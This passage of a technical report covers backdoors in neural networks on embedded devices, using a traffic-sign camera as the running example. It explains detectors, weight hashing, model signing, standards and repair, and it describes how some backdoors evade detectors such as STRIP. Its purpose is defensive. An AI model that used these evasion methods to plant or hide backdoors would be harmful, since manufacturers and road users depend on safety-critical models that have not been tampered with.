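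Black-box testing can still help find cruder backdoors, such as a yellow square that works on every stop sign, but the theorem means that a clean result doesn't prove there is no backdoor. Camera noise would also destroy the signature, because one wrong bit makes it invalid, just as noise would destroy ImpNet's picture trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some disturbance.

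### Testing the model that ships

A scan of the supplier's floating-point file can miss backdoors that appear only after conversion or compilation. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* ran Neural Cleanse on models whose backdoor stayed inactive until conversion, and whenever the scanner ran stably, its anomaly index was below 2, the usual threshold for flagging a model. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* also ran its detectors on compressed models. It is therefore safest to test the final integer model, compiled with the production tools and running on the production chip.

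Trigger inversion doesn't work directly on an integer model. It improves a patch by following small changes in the model's error, but in an integer model a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in rounding. An engineer can get around this by multiplying each stored integer by its step size, so that 24 with a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.24, and running the search on the resulting floating-point model. That model includes the effect of rounding the weights, but not the effects of the compiler or the chip.

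The engineer should then try the reconstructed patches on the device itself. With one patch for each of the Pico's 43 classes and 200 photographs per patch, the test uses 8,600 images and takes about eight minutes at 55 milliseconds per image. Searching for patches entirely on the device is much slower. Trying 10,000 patches per class on 100 photographs each would take one board 27 days, though 30 boards could finish in a day. Neither test would reveal a hardware trojan that activates only when a second condition is also met.

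Many manufacturers can't do most of this, because they buy the model as a compiled library or as a chip with its memory locked against reading. The table shows what each method needs.

| Method | What the tester needs | Can a buyer of a locked model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | training data and neuron values | no |
| Neural Cleanse | readable weights and some ordinary pictures | only the pictures |
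| ABS | control over single neurons and some ordinary pictures | only the pictures |
| Weight classifier | readable weights and many reference models | reference models, if it trains them |
| Student models | readable weights and ordinary pictures | only the pictures |
| Last-layer scan | last-layer weights and a clean profile | no |
| Trying known patches | the device and ordinary pictures | yes |

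The supplier could fill most of these gaps by handing over the integer weights, their step sizes and a description of the network. For a model like the Pico's, these fit in a file of about 40 KB, but the supplier may regard that file as its product.

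## Detecting a backdoor on a device in use

Even when a buyer can't read a locked model's weights, an engineer can record the images that go into the device, the answers that come out, how long each answer takes and how much power the chip draws. The manufacturer can also check whether the stored weights have changed, and can compare one unit with thousands of others. A device in use may receive the real trigger, which factory testers have to guess. Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations to filter inputs and monitor models continuously, in addition to checking where the models came from.

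Timing is the least useful of these signals. A small network normally does the same multiplications whatever the picture shows, so models A and B would both take 55 milliseconds, with or without a yellow square. Timing could expose a cruder backdoor, such as extra code in a compiled program that skips the network when the trigger appears.

### Blending the input with other pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known check on inputs, which blends an input with other pictures and measures how much the model's answers vary. A sound model should give many different answers when a stop sign is blended with pictures of other signs. But if the stop sign carries a trigger that works on any picture, a backdoored model should keep giving the attacker's answer whatever the blend.

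The device makes N copies of the incoming picture and blends each with a different clean picture from a stored set. The model classifies all the copies, and the device measures how uncertain the answers are by calculating their average entropy:

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n. If there are three classes and the model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% for one copy, that copy's entropy is 1.49. If it gives them 99.9%, 0.05% and 0.05%, the entropy is 0.012. The device flags the picture if the average entropy over all copies is below a threshold.

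The engineer can set the threshold without having seen a trigger. On clean German road signs, Gao and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the values follow a bell curve, 1% of them fall below 0.53 − 2.33 × 0.19, or about 0.09, compared with the paper's threshold of 0.081. The table shows how many triggered pictures got past the detector when Gao and colleagues accepted false alarms on 1% of clean ones. Each row is based on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures, with 100 blended copies of each.

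| Pictures and trigger | Entropy threshold | Triggered pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, small square | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Digits, heart the size of the picture | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0.38 | 0% |
| German road signs, small trigger | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%, but the first row of the table is an exception. The results are still strong. They also held for a faint cartoon cat covering the whole picture, a type of trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss, and for ten different triggers in one model. Detection was slightly worse on a shallow three-layer network, where 0.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures went undetected. That matters for embedded devices because even the road-sign model in the table has 14 times as many parameters as the Pico's model.

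### Triggers that STRIP misses

STRIP relies on the trigger working on every kind of picture. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that made the model label pictures from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures still differed somewhat, but the researchers concluded that STRIP is ineffective against such backdoors because a defender has no triggered pictures to learn the difference from. Model B's backdoor is of this kind if its yellow square works only on stop signs.

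An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to give uncertain answers to blended pictures that contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues tried one version, which raised the entropy of clean pictures above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A buyer would notice that when setting the threshold. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoided this by making the entropies of clean and triggered pictures nearly identical and keeping both in a normal range. The attack still succeeded 95.16% of the time, and clean accuracy was 97.36%, down from 99.12% without this change.

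Backdoors built into a network's design can also evade detection. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP flagged none of 20 pictures containing the trigger, but this was a very small test, and all the pictures came from one class. If a backdoor responds to a fault inside the chip, the picture contains no trigger for STRIP to detect.

### The cost of checking every picture

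A device that takes 20 milliseconds per picture needs 2 seconds to classify 100 blended copies. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. The Pico would need 5.5 seconds, during which the car would travel 76 metres.

Fewer copies may be enough, since Gao and colleagues found that they could still completely separate clean road-sign pictures from triggered ones with about 10. Their graphics processor classified the 10 copies together in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for a single picture. A microcontroller has to classify the copies one at a time, so the Pico would need 0.55 seconds.

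False alarms are an even bigger problem. At 10 decisions a second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the device raises

10 × 3,600 × 0.01 = 360

false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If one picture in 100,000 contains the trigger, the same hour brings 0.36 triggered pictures on average. Only about one alarm in a thousand would then be real, even if the detector never missed.

A traffic-sign camera could run the check only when it is about to report a new sign. With 120 new signs an hour, it would raise about one false alarm an hour, and it would have time for the half-second that 10 copies take. This is a better option than waiting for three alarms in a row. Waiting would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours if the errors were independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so an odd clean picture would often set off all three. It would also miss a trigger that affects only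 a single frame.

The car then has to respond to the alarm. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that corrects the model's answer by adjusting the model's internal values while it processes the picture, without changing any weights. The method relies on a separate detector and assumes that every picture the detector flags contains the trigger, so a false alarm could make it change a correct answer.

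### Detectors built for small hardware

CLEANN, which Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020) designed for embedded devices, avoids running the network many times on each picture. It learns what clean pictures look like from a small unlabelled collection (430 pictures for the road signs) and then checks for anything that doesn't fit.

CLEANN divides the picture into patches, 4 by 4 pixels for the road signs, and converts each into a set of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. It then rebuilds each patch from at most five entries in a learned dictionary of 1,000. Ordinary pieces of road sign come out nearly right, but an artificial trigger with a lot of fine detail comes out badly, so CLEANN masks that part of the picture. A sticky note has less fine detail and may pass, so CLEANN makes a similar check on the features just before the network's last layer. It also replaces those features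 with the rebuilt ones, which often restores the correct answer.

| Pictures and trigger | Attack success before and after | Loss of clean accuracy | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 100%, 0% | 0.1 points | 98.7% |
| Road signs, square | 99.4%, 0% | 0 points | 94.7% |
| Road signs, Firefox logo | 99.8%, 1.7% | 0.4 points | 83.5% |
| Faces, square | 93.5%, 0% | 0.8 points | 70.1% |
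| Faces, watermark | 58.6%, 0% | 2.0 points | 41.4% |

A patch-based check must rarely flag a clean patch, because one suspicious patch is enough to flag the whole picture. A 32-by-32-pixel picture of a road sign has 64 patches, so keeping false alarms to 1% of clean pictures requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 6,400 per patch, if the patches are independent. CLEANN reduces false alarms by ignoring small isolated spots, but this could also cause it to miss a trigger made of scattered pixels.

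The hardware that Javaheripi and colleagues call embedded is much more powerful than a Pico. On the processor of a Jetson TX2, a board for robots and similar machines, the defence handled 11 pictures a second. On a server's graphics processor it handled only 28, because the rebuilding has to be done one step at a time. Javaheripi and colleagues also designed circuits for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. These did the rebuilding up to 10 times as fast as ordinary processors and up to 18 times as fast as graphics processors. The two road-sign dictionaries contain 83,700 numbers, which even at one byte each would take up more than twice as much flash as the Pico's whole model.

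Two defences from late 2026 need far less computation per picture. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reduces the network's internal values to a 64-bit code and some counts, and combines the scores of six detectors to decide whether the picture is suspicious. The circuits designed for it add 19% to 20% to the time per picture and need 4 to 22 KB of memory with 8-bit numbers. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 1.9% at the chosen setting, with a clean accuracy of 97.8%.

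The team's second defence, described in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026), filters every picture without first deciding whether it is suspicious. The engineer records the network's internal values on triggered pictures, subtracts the average for clean ones, and finds the 18 directions in which they differ most. In use, the filter weakens whatever lies along those directions:

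h′ = h − 0.78 · V Vᵀ h

Here h is the list of internal values and V contains the 18 directions. If a trigger adds 10 units along one of these directions, 2.2 units remain. Attack success fell to 2.07% on average, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.24 points. Removing too many directions damages the model. In one test, clean accuracy fell to 57% when 100 directions were removed instead of 18.

To set up either defence, the engineer needs pictures with the attacker's triggers, which is a serious practical weakness. A manufacturer that had those pictures could take a few more and confirm the backdoor directly. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They also calibrated the filter on four kinds of trigger and tested it on four others, which succeeded in only 2.14% of attacks. But all eight triggers led to the same wrong answer in the same model, so calibrating on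 four of them probably revealed much about the rest. The paper on the lock calls that defence "trigger-oblivious" but leaves unseen triggers to future work.

The two papers also report identical clean accuracies, to two decimal places, for all 126 combinations of model, poisoning rate and number of triggers that both cover. Two different defences are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the measurements should be repeated before anyone relies on them. The filter's speed, between 0.03 and 0.07 milliseconds per picture, was measured on a workstation graphics card. Its smallest table of directions takes up 0.12 MB, about three times the size of the Pico's model.

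### Listening to the power supply

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes. The owner of a device with a locked model can measure this variation from outside by putting a small resistor in the supply line and recording the voltage across it. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) used such measurements to detect manipulated inputs on two microcontrollers, an ARM Cortex-M4 and a Cortex-M33.

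For each class, they recorded the chip's power use while it computed the network's last layer on inputs known to be harmless. They filtered out most of the noise, chose one recording as a template and measured how closely the others matched it. In use, the monitor compares each new recording with the template for the class the model has just predicted. The monitor raises an alarm if the match is much worse than usual for that class.

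AdvScan missed 40 manipulated inputs and raised no false alarms across 318,400 inputs. By Paul and Zuzak's figures, a version running on the microcontroller would take about 2.6 milliseconds to deliver a checked answer, compared with just under 1 millisecond for the unchecked model. Another version runs on a second chip and doesn't delay the answer, because it can raise its alarm after the microcontroller has answered.

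The only manipulated inputs Paul and Zuzak tested were adversarial examples, so the result doesn't show that AdvScan can detect backdoor triggers. It might, because marked stop signs and genuine "80" signs produce different internal values, a difference that activation clustering relies on. Paul and Zuzak also cite the paper on ABS for their premise that manipulated inputs cause unusual neuron activity. But nobody had tampered with the models in these tests, and an attacker who controls the training can make the internal values for marked stop signs and genuine "80" signs more alike.

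The statistics also need a closer look. Paul and Zuzak give the formula for their test as

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n)

where x̄ is the average match of n harmless recordings, s is their standard deviation and μ₀ is the match of the new one. With 100 recordings, a new one that is half a standard deviation from the average gives t = 5, which is already beyond their alarm threshold of about 4.7. On a bell curve, 62% of harmless inputs lie at least that far out. Since they report no false alarms, they probably divided by s alone. Their threshold would then allow one false alarm in 100,000 inputs, or about one every three hours at 10 decisions a second. That would be a thousand times better than STRIP's 1%, if it held outside the laboratory.

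Power consumption also changes with temperature and age, and Paul and Zuzak expect users to recalibrate the monitor from time to time. A new model or chip requires new recordings. Making 100 recordings for each of the 43 road signs would take the Pico about four minutes, plus processing time. The templates, at 10 KB each, would fit in its flash, but not all at once in its working memory.

### Checking the stored weights

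A neural network keeps running after a weight changes, so the device has to check for changes. The simplest check is a checksum. If three weights are 24, −13 and 127, their sum is 138. Flipping the first bit of 24 turns it into −104 and the sum into 10, which reveals the change. An attacker could keep the sum the same by raising one weight by 5 and lowering another by 5. A cryptographic hash prevents that, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same hash.

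Hashing a model takes little time, even on a small device. At 100 processor cycles per byte, the Pico would need about 28 milliseconds to hash its 36.8 KB model, half the time it takes to classify one picture. It could repeat the check every minute without a noticeable delay. The reference hash must either be stored where an attacker can't change it or carry the manufacturer's digital signature.

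Malicious firmware could falsely report that the hash is correct. Remote attestation makes this harder by having a server check the device. The server sends a fresh random number, and the device hashes it together with the weights and the firmware, then signs the result with a secret key. The random number stops the device from reusing an old response. Raik Brinkmann, then head of the chip-verification company OneSpin Solutions, says in Semiconductor Engineering that a manufacturer must also know which chip it is communicating with. He suggests giving each chip an identity that becomes available only when the customer activates it, not in the factory.

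An attacker who can change the hashing code could alter the weights in use, keep a clean copy elsewhere and hash that copy instead. The Pico's flash has ample room for one. The key and the hashing code should therefore be in a part of the chip that ordinary firmware can't modify.

These methods detect only changes made after the manufacturer calculated the reference hash. If model B already had its backdoor by then, every camera running it would still pass attestation. A hash of the flash memory also does not detect the memory attacks and hardware trojans described earlier, because they leave the stored weights unchanged.

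### Self-tests in idle time

Wally Rhines, then chief executive of the chip-design software maker Mentor, worried about products that change their behaviour after they are verified and sold. He told Semiconductor Engineering that Mentor sold a product that tests parts of a chip when the chip is idle. It runs the tests through JTAG, a standard test connection, and uses criteria the manufacturer sets. He expected similar tests for neural networks.

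For the traffic-sign camera, a self-test could run 1,000 stored pictures through the model. The pictures would fill 1 MB, half of the flash, and the test would take 55 seconds. It should compare the model's exact scores with a trusted reference, because comparing only the answers could miss small changes. Scores from integer arithmetic should match exactly, so altering even a few weights would probably change the scores detectably. Unlike a hash of the flash, the self-test also covers the working memory and the arithmetic. It might reveal an accelerator that secretly replaces weights, provided the reference scores come from different hardware and the hardware trojan doesn't switch itself off during tests. The test connection needs strong protection, because an attacker could use it to read or change the model.

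A self-test with ordinary pictures can't find a backdoor that has been there from the start. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that feeding test inputs to a deployed model can confirm a backdoor directly, but only if the tester guesses the trigger. How hard that is depends on the trigger. A plain grey square of 4 by 4 pixels could be in any of 841 positions on the Pico's picture and have any of 256 shades. Trying all 215,296 combinations on one stop sign would take 3.3 hours, so a parked car could do it overnight. If each of the 16 pixels can be either black or white, there are about 55 million possibilities, and the search would take one car 35 days. A thousand cars could divide that work and finish in about 50 minutes, since they all have the same model. If each pixel can have any of 256 shades, there are too many possibilities for any fleet to try.

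A manufacturer that has the weights can search for backdoors much faster on a computer, so searching on the devices makes most sense for backdoors that depend on the chip or the compiled program.

### Comparing many devices

Martin Scott, then chief technology officer at Rambus, suggested looking for many devices that start behaving oddly in the same way at the same time. He told Semiconductor Engineering that this could be a sign of a coordinated attack, and that the manufacturer could respond by sending an alert or disconnecting the devices. Rambus sold security technology for chips and connected devices, so Scott, like Rhines, had a commercial interest in the idea. He considered hidden code in machine learning models a less common concern than attackers using machine learning to find weaknesses from outside. The article describes how both proposals would work but gives no detection rates.

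Comparing devices could work well against a sticker that stays on a real sign. Suppose 500 cars with model B pass a stop sign in a day and report what they read. At the error rates in the earlier example, two or three would read "80" if their cameras were sound, but about 490 would if the sign had a yellow square on it. The manufacturer would have to compare their readings with a map or with earlier readings at the same place, because comparing the cars only with one another wouldn't reveal an error that nearly all of them make. The cars would also have to include their locations in their reports, which raises privacy concerns, and the basic Pico has no radio to send them.

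Many devices can also fail at the same time without a backdoor. A low sun can dazzle every camera on the same road, and a software update can change thousands of units overnight. Adding STRIP's alarms to the reports wouldn't help much, since 100,000 cameras with 360 false alarms an hour each would send 36 million false alarms an hour.

If the attacker shows the trigger to one car for a second and then removes it, the manufacturer has hardly anything to compare. It receives one wrong reading from a type of camera that already misreads about 54 pictures per 1,000. The weights haven't changed, so the hash still matches, and a self-test that night would miss the backdoor unless it happened to include the trigger. A check like STRIP could have flagged the picture as it came in, but the camera would also have needed to save it. With 1 MB set aside for flagged pictures and 360 false alarms an hour,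 new pictures would overwrite the saved one in under three hours.

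## Signed records, standards and repair in the field

Tests on a finished device can miss any trigger that the tester doesn't guess, so some researchers also want to secure every step in making the model. Clifford and colleagues came to this view after building ImpNet, a backdoor that a tampered compiler adds. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who worked on ImpNet, wrote that "you need to assure the provenance of the whole chain", by which he meant the model, the compiler, the training data and even the order of the data (quoted in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*). Provenance is a checkable record of where each of these came from and who changed it.

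### A record for one camera

A complete record for the traffic-sign camera would have at least eight links. The table is a sketch of who could sign each one.

| Link | Who signs | What the signature covers | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and labels | the collector | a hash of every picture and label | poison added before signing |
| Random seed | supplier and buyer | the number and how they drew it | a search through other settings |
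| Training code | supplier | exact versions of the program and libraries | a flaw already in a library |
| Floating-point weights | supplier | the file, plus hashes of the data, seed and code | training that didn't follow the record |
| Quantiser | its developer, then the manufacturer | the tool, the sample images and the resulting integers | tampered rounding |
| Compiler | its developer, then the manufacturer | the tool and the machine code it produced | a trigger detector in the machine code |
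| Firmware image | manufacturer | everything that goes into the flash | any fault from an earlier link |
| Chip | chip maker | the chip's type and identity | a hardware trojan |

A signature proves only that somebody with the secret key approved a particular set of bytes. Clifford and colleagues note that users of a signed model still have to trust the signer's entire supply chain. If the collector's photographs already included stop signs with yellow squares, all eight signatures on model B could still be valid.

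The record becomes more useful if each entry also identifies its inputs. The manufacturer could sign a statement that a certain version of the converter, given these weights and these 500 sample images, produced these integers. An auditor with the same files could then repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the tool, which would expose tampered rounding such as QURA's. The auditor can check the compiler in the same way if it always gives the same output for the same input. Training is harder to repeat exactly, and a physical circuit can't be hashed the way a file can.

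Repeating a compilation doesn't help if both copies of the compiler contain the same backdoor. Programmers have built a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, but Clifford and colleagues point out that software helped produce the proof, so users have to trust that software too. They also considered compiling each layer of a network with a different tool, so that no single compiler handles both the picture and the final answer. They don't recommend this, because one tampered compiler for the first layer could still do serious damage and every additional compiler gives attackers another target.

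They advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and any proprietary compiler that outsiders can't verify. They also want compiler teams to watch their source code closely, even if that means supporting fewer types of chip. That would be a real drawback for embedded devices, which use many different chips.

### Model signing

Software developers have signed their programs for decades, but common tools for signing models are recent. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library that hashes a model's files and signs the result. Google developed it with the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

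According to OpenSSF, the signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an identity provider, as on many websites, and doesn't need to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user then checks the model against a named identity and provider. This check matters because a stranger can sign a backdoored model under their own identity, and the signature will be valid.

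Large publishers adopted the method quickly. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the common format that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and OpenSSF has since built it into NGC and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. However, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labelled "alpha", which normally means an early test version. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published a paper on signing that sets out maturity levels for adopters and lists further standardisation as a future task.

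Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing models as detecting tampering after training. With a signature, users of the mismatched file in the Caffe Model Zoo could have told whether the author or somebody else had changed it.

Converting a signed model to 8-bit integers for an embedded device changes nearly every byte, so the original signature no longer matches. Compiling the model into machine code has the same effect. A camera maker could therefore download a model with a valid NVIDIA signature and ship a version that NVIDIA never signed. The manufacturer has to sign the converted model and keep the statement that connects it to the original.

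### Secure boot and bills of materials

On the device, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware whenever the chip starts. The chip holds a small program that nobody can rewrite, along with the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software may then check another piece, until the whole firmware is running. The check must include the weights, because if a designer stores the model in a separate part of the flash so that it's easy to update, and secure boot covers only the program, an attacker can replace the model with another without changing any signed code.

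The Pico 2's chip has secure boot, which the original Pico's chip lacks. Secure boot can't detect changes made to the weights in memory after startup, and it doesn't keep the model secret. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI*, a discussion among chip and security specialists, Nicole Fern of the test-equipment maker Keysight warns that somebody who reads out the flash chip can get a copy of the entire network. Several attacks on hardware begin with such a copy.

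A bill of materials is a list of everything in a product. For software, it names each library and its version, so a company can quickly find which products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. A machine-learning bill of materials adds the model, its data sets and details of its training. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software lists, added entries for models in 2023 and 2024. A supplier can use either format to record the random seed with the other training details.

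Such a list is most useful after a problem is found, such as poisoned pictures in a public data set, because it shows which products used that data. But the supplier writes the list and may carelessly or deliberately leave out a data set. The buyer needs signed hashes, and ideally a repeated conversion or training run, to check that the list matches the product.

### What chip and security engineers have asked for

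A full record takes time and money, and not every product needs one. Rob Aitken of Arm, comparing data to things people buy, told Semiconductor Engineering that nobody investigates the history of a pen, but a car's buyer needs to know all its previous owners, and the state wants to know who buys it next. By that standard, a signature on the firmware could be enough for a toy that responds to clapping, while a camera that influences a car's speed would justify all eight links. Aitken also wanted a way to measure security. An engineer who asks for three more months to make a chip safer has to tell the boss what the company will get in return, and "more secure" is hard to value.

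Raik Brinkmann, then at OneSpin Solutions, wanted each chip to have an identity, and he wanted a continuous check that the data a device sends back comes from its chip and hasn't been altered on the way. He suggested blockchain, a shared ledger in which past entries are very hard to change. Such a check would matter if the manufacturer trained its next model on pictures from its own cameras. It would stop an attacker from sending fake pictures in a camera's name, but not from putting yellow squares on real stop signs and letting genuine cameras photograph them.

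Lee Harrison, who works on automotive chips at Siemens EDA, said in the more recent discussion that developers used to take all the training data they could get, but that organisations are now forming to certify data as trustworthy. He didn't explain what they would test. A certificate could reliably record who took the photographs and who labelled them. Certifying that the photographs contain no backdoor would be harder. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an inspector can't in general tell a planted pattern from one that occurred naturally.

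Scott Best of Rambus asked for a model on a device to be private, authentic and fresh, meaning that it is the current version and not an old one that somebody has put back. Mike Borza of the chip-design software company Synopsys said that changing a model inside the device can have the same effect as poisoning its training data, which is a reason to extend the record to the hardware. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*, Raj Jammy of MITRE Engenuity, a US technology foundation, wanted to know the origin and version of every block of circuitry and whether it includes earlier fixes, because designers often reuse blocks from older chips.

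These requests come from experienced engineers, some of whose employers sell the remedies, and none includes a measured result. It is also unclear who would pay. Serge Leef of Microsoft compared selling chip security to selling vitamins instead of life-saving drugs, because the seller first has to convince customers that they have a problem. Many customers reply that they have no security experts and that nothing has ever happened to them.

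### What standards and laws require

The most detailed of the new standards is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards organisations until 30 September 2026 to publish it. It separates requirements for companies ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

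The mandatory provisions require developers to keep an audit trail for their models and data sets, publish hashes of any model components they pass on, and test a system's security before release. Anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun its evaluations. A company that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and share the justification with users.

ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where they obtained public training data and how they used it, and recommends including the web address and the time of collection. For the German sign photographs, such a record would let a manufacturer check a later report of poisoning against its own copy, but it wouldn't help anyone find the poison before such a report.

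The standard never mentions backdoors or seeds. A supplier could choose its random seed by search and still meet the provisions on data sources and hashes. ETSI says that others can use the published hashes to verify a component's authenticity, but this is true only if the hashes come from a trustworthy place. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

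*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary NIST guide that covers backdoors at length and also discusses tampering with random numbers. It describes an attack on dropout that makes a model worse at recognising chosen classes. Vassilev and colleagues note that the randomness in training makes a training program harder to verify with methods that work for other software. They call designing models that can withstand poisoning through the supply chain "a critical open problem".

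European law is less specific. Article 15 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against attacks on their training data and on pre-trained components. The article covers poisoned photographs and backdoored starting weights, but doesn't mention random seeds. As adopted, the Act also leaves most systems in cars to separate vehicle legislation, which must take these requirements into account in future.

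The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law of 2024, covers most products with digital parts. It requires manufacturers to provide security updates and to keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the main components. Under the law as adopted, manufacturers must report exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most of the obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Its basic security requirements mention neither poisoned training data nor seeds. The law covers doorbell cameras but exempts cars and medical devices because they have their own rules.

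For cars, two United Nations regulations that took effect in 2021 are more important. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 requires them to control and document software updates. Both treat a model like any other software. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. A natural trigger fits that description well, since it is dangerous even if nobody intends to exploit it.

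### Repairing a model with a known backdoor

Once an engineer has found a backdoor, the best repair for a small model is usually to discard the weights, remove the poisoned pictures and train again. Retraining a model as small as the sign recogniser takes little computing, and the signed record would show which pictures to remove. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack on a model in use back to the training examples responsible. This technique requires the training data, so a company that bought a finished model without the data may have to repair the existing weights instead.

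Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, usually on clean pictures. This may not remove a backdoor. In the earlier toy model, for example, clean pictures don't change b, the weight for the yellow square. If the engineer knows the trigger and adds pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, correctly labelled "stop", training lowers b until the octagon outweighs the square and the trigger stops working. A scanner that reconstructs triggers can supply the pattern, but if it reconstructs the wrong one, fine-tuning may leave the real backdoor in place.

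An engineer can prune a network by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, as the trigger neurons in BadNets did. Fine-pruning combines this with further training to recover lost accuracy. It fails if the trigger neurons also recognise ordinary signs, which is more likely in a tiny network with few neurons to spare.

Other methods change the whole model. Reese and colleagues describe one called SEAM, which first trains the network on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by training the network on a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Another method, ETF-FT, replaces the weights of the last layer with a fixed arrangement in which every class is equally far from every other, and retrains the earlier layers to fit. Neither method requires the engineer to know the trigger. Both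 change floating-point weights, so an engineer who has only the integer weights from a camera must convert them to floating point first and quantise the model again afterwards.

TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR₀ − ASR₁)/ASR₀ × ACC₁/ACC₀

Here ASR is attack success rate, ACC is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. Suppose a repair cuts model B's attack success rate from 98% to 20% and its clean accuracy from 94.5% to 90%. The fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.76. Even with that score, the camera would still misread one marked stop sign in five. For a model that never had a backdoor, fidelity is the share of its accuracy that remains after the repair.

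The table gives results on traffic-sign models from the programme's 2024 round.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most harm to clean models, so a buyer shouldn't prune every model as a precaution. The version tested was simple, and a more careful one might do better. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged. Both use a second network to compare the values each picture produces inside the model with those from 300 reference pictures. One method can then reject the picture, and the other can correct the values. Reese and colleagues report the correcting method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97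 in another, but it is far ahead with either figure. They trained the second network on TrojAI's labelled sign models, which most manufacturers don't have. The device also has to run the second network on every picture it checks.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods reduce the danger, but the engineer can't be certain that no part of the backdoor remains. Reese and colleagues suggest combining a lightweight filter on the device with slower correction of the model elsewhere.

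### Learning the trigger rule from examples

Some backdoors respond to a rule instead of one fixed pattern, so blocking known triggers won't stop an attacker who can make new ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can recover such a rule if the attacker planted it only through the labels of poisoned examples.

A training program that turns labelled examples into a working backdoor has learned from them the rule for when the backdoor activates. A defender who has just as many examples, with and without triggers, can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the attacker's program, and the backdoor won't work. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor whose rule the defender couldn't learn.

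The proof assumes the defender has the full weights and a representative set of triggered inputs. After an attack on the road, a manufacturer might have one photograph, or none if the camera has overwritten it. The result also doesn't apply when the attacker tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights directly, as in the cosine and signature backdoors. It doesn't cover poisoned pictures that an attacker has optimised to suit a secret trigger. Knowing the rule doesn't remove the backdoor, but it lets the engineer make unlimited triggered pictures for fine-tuning and testing.

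### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

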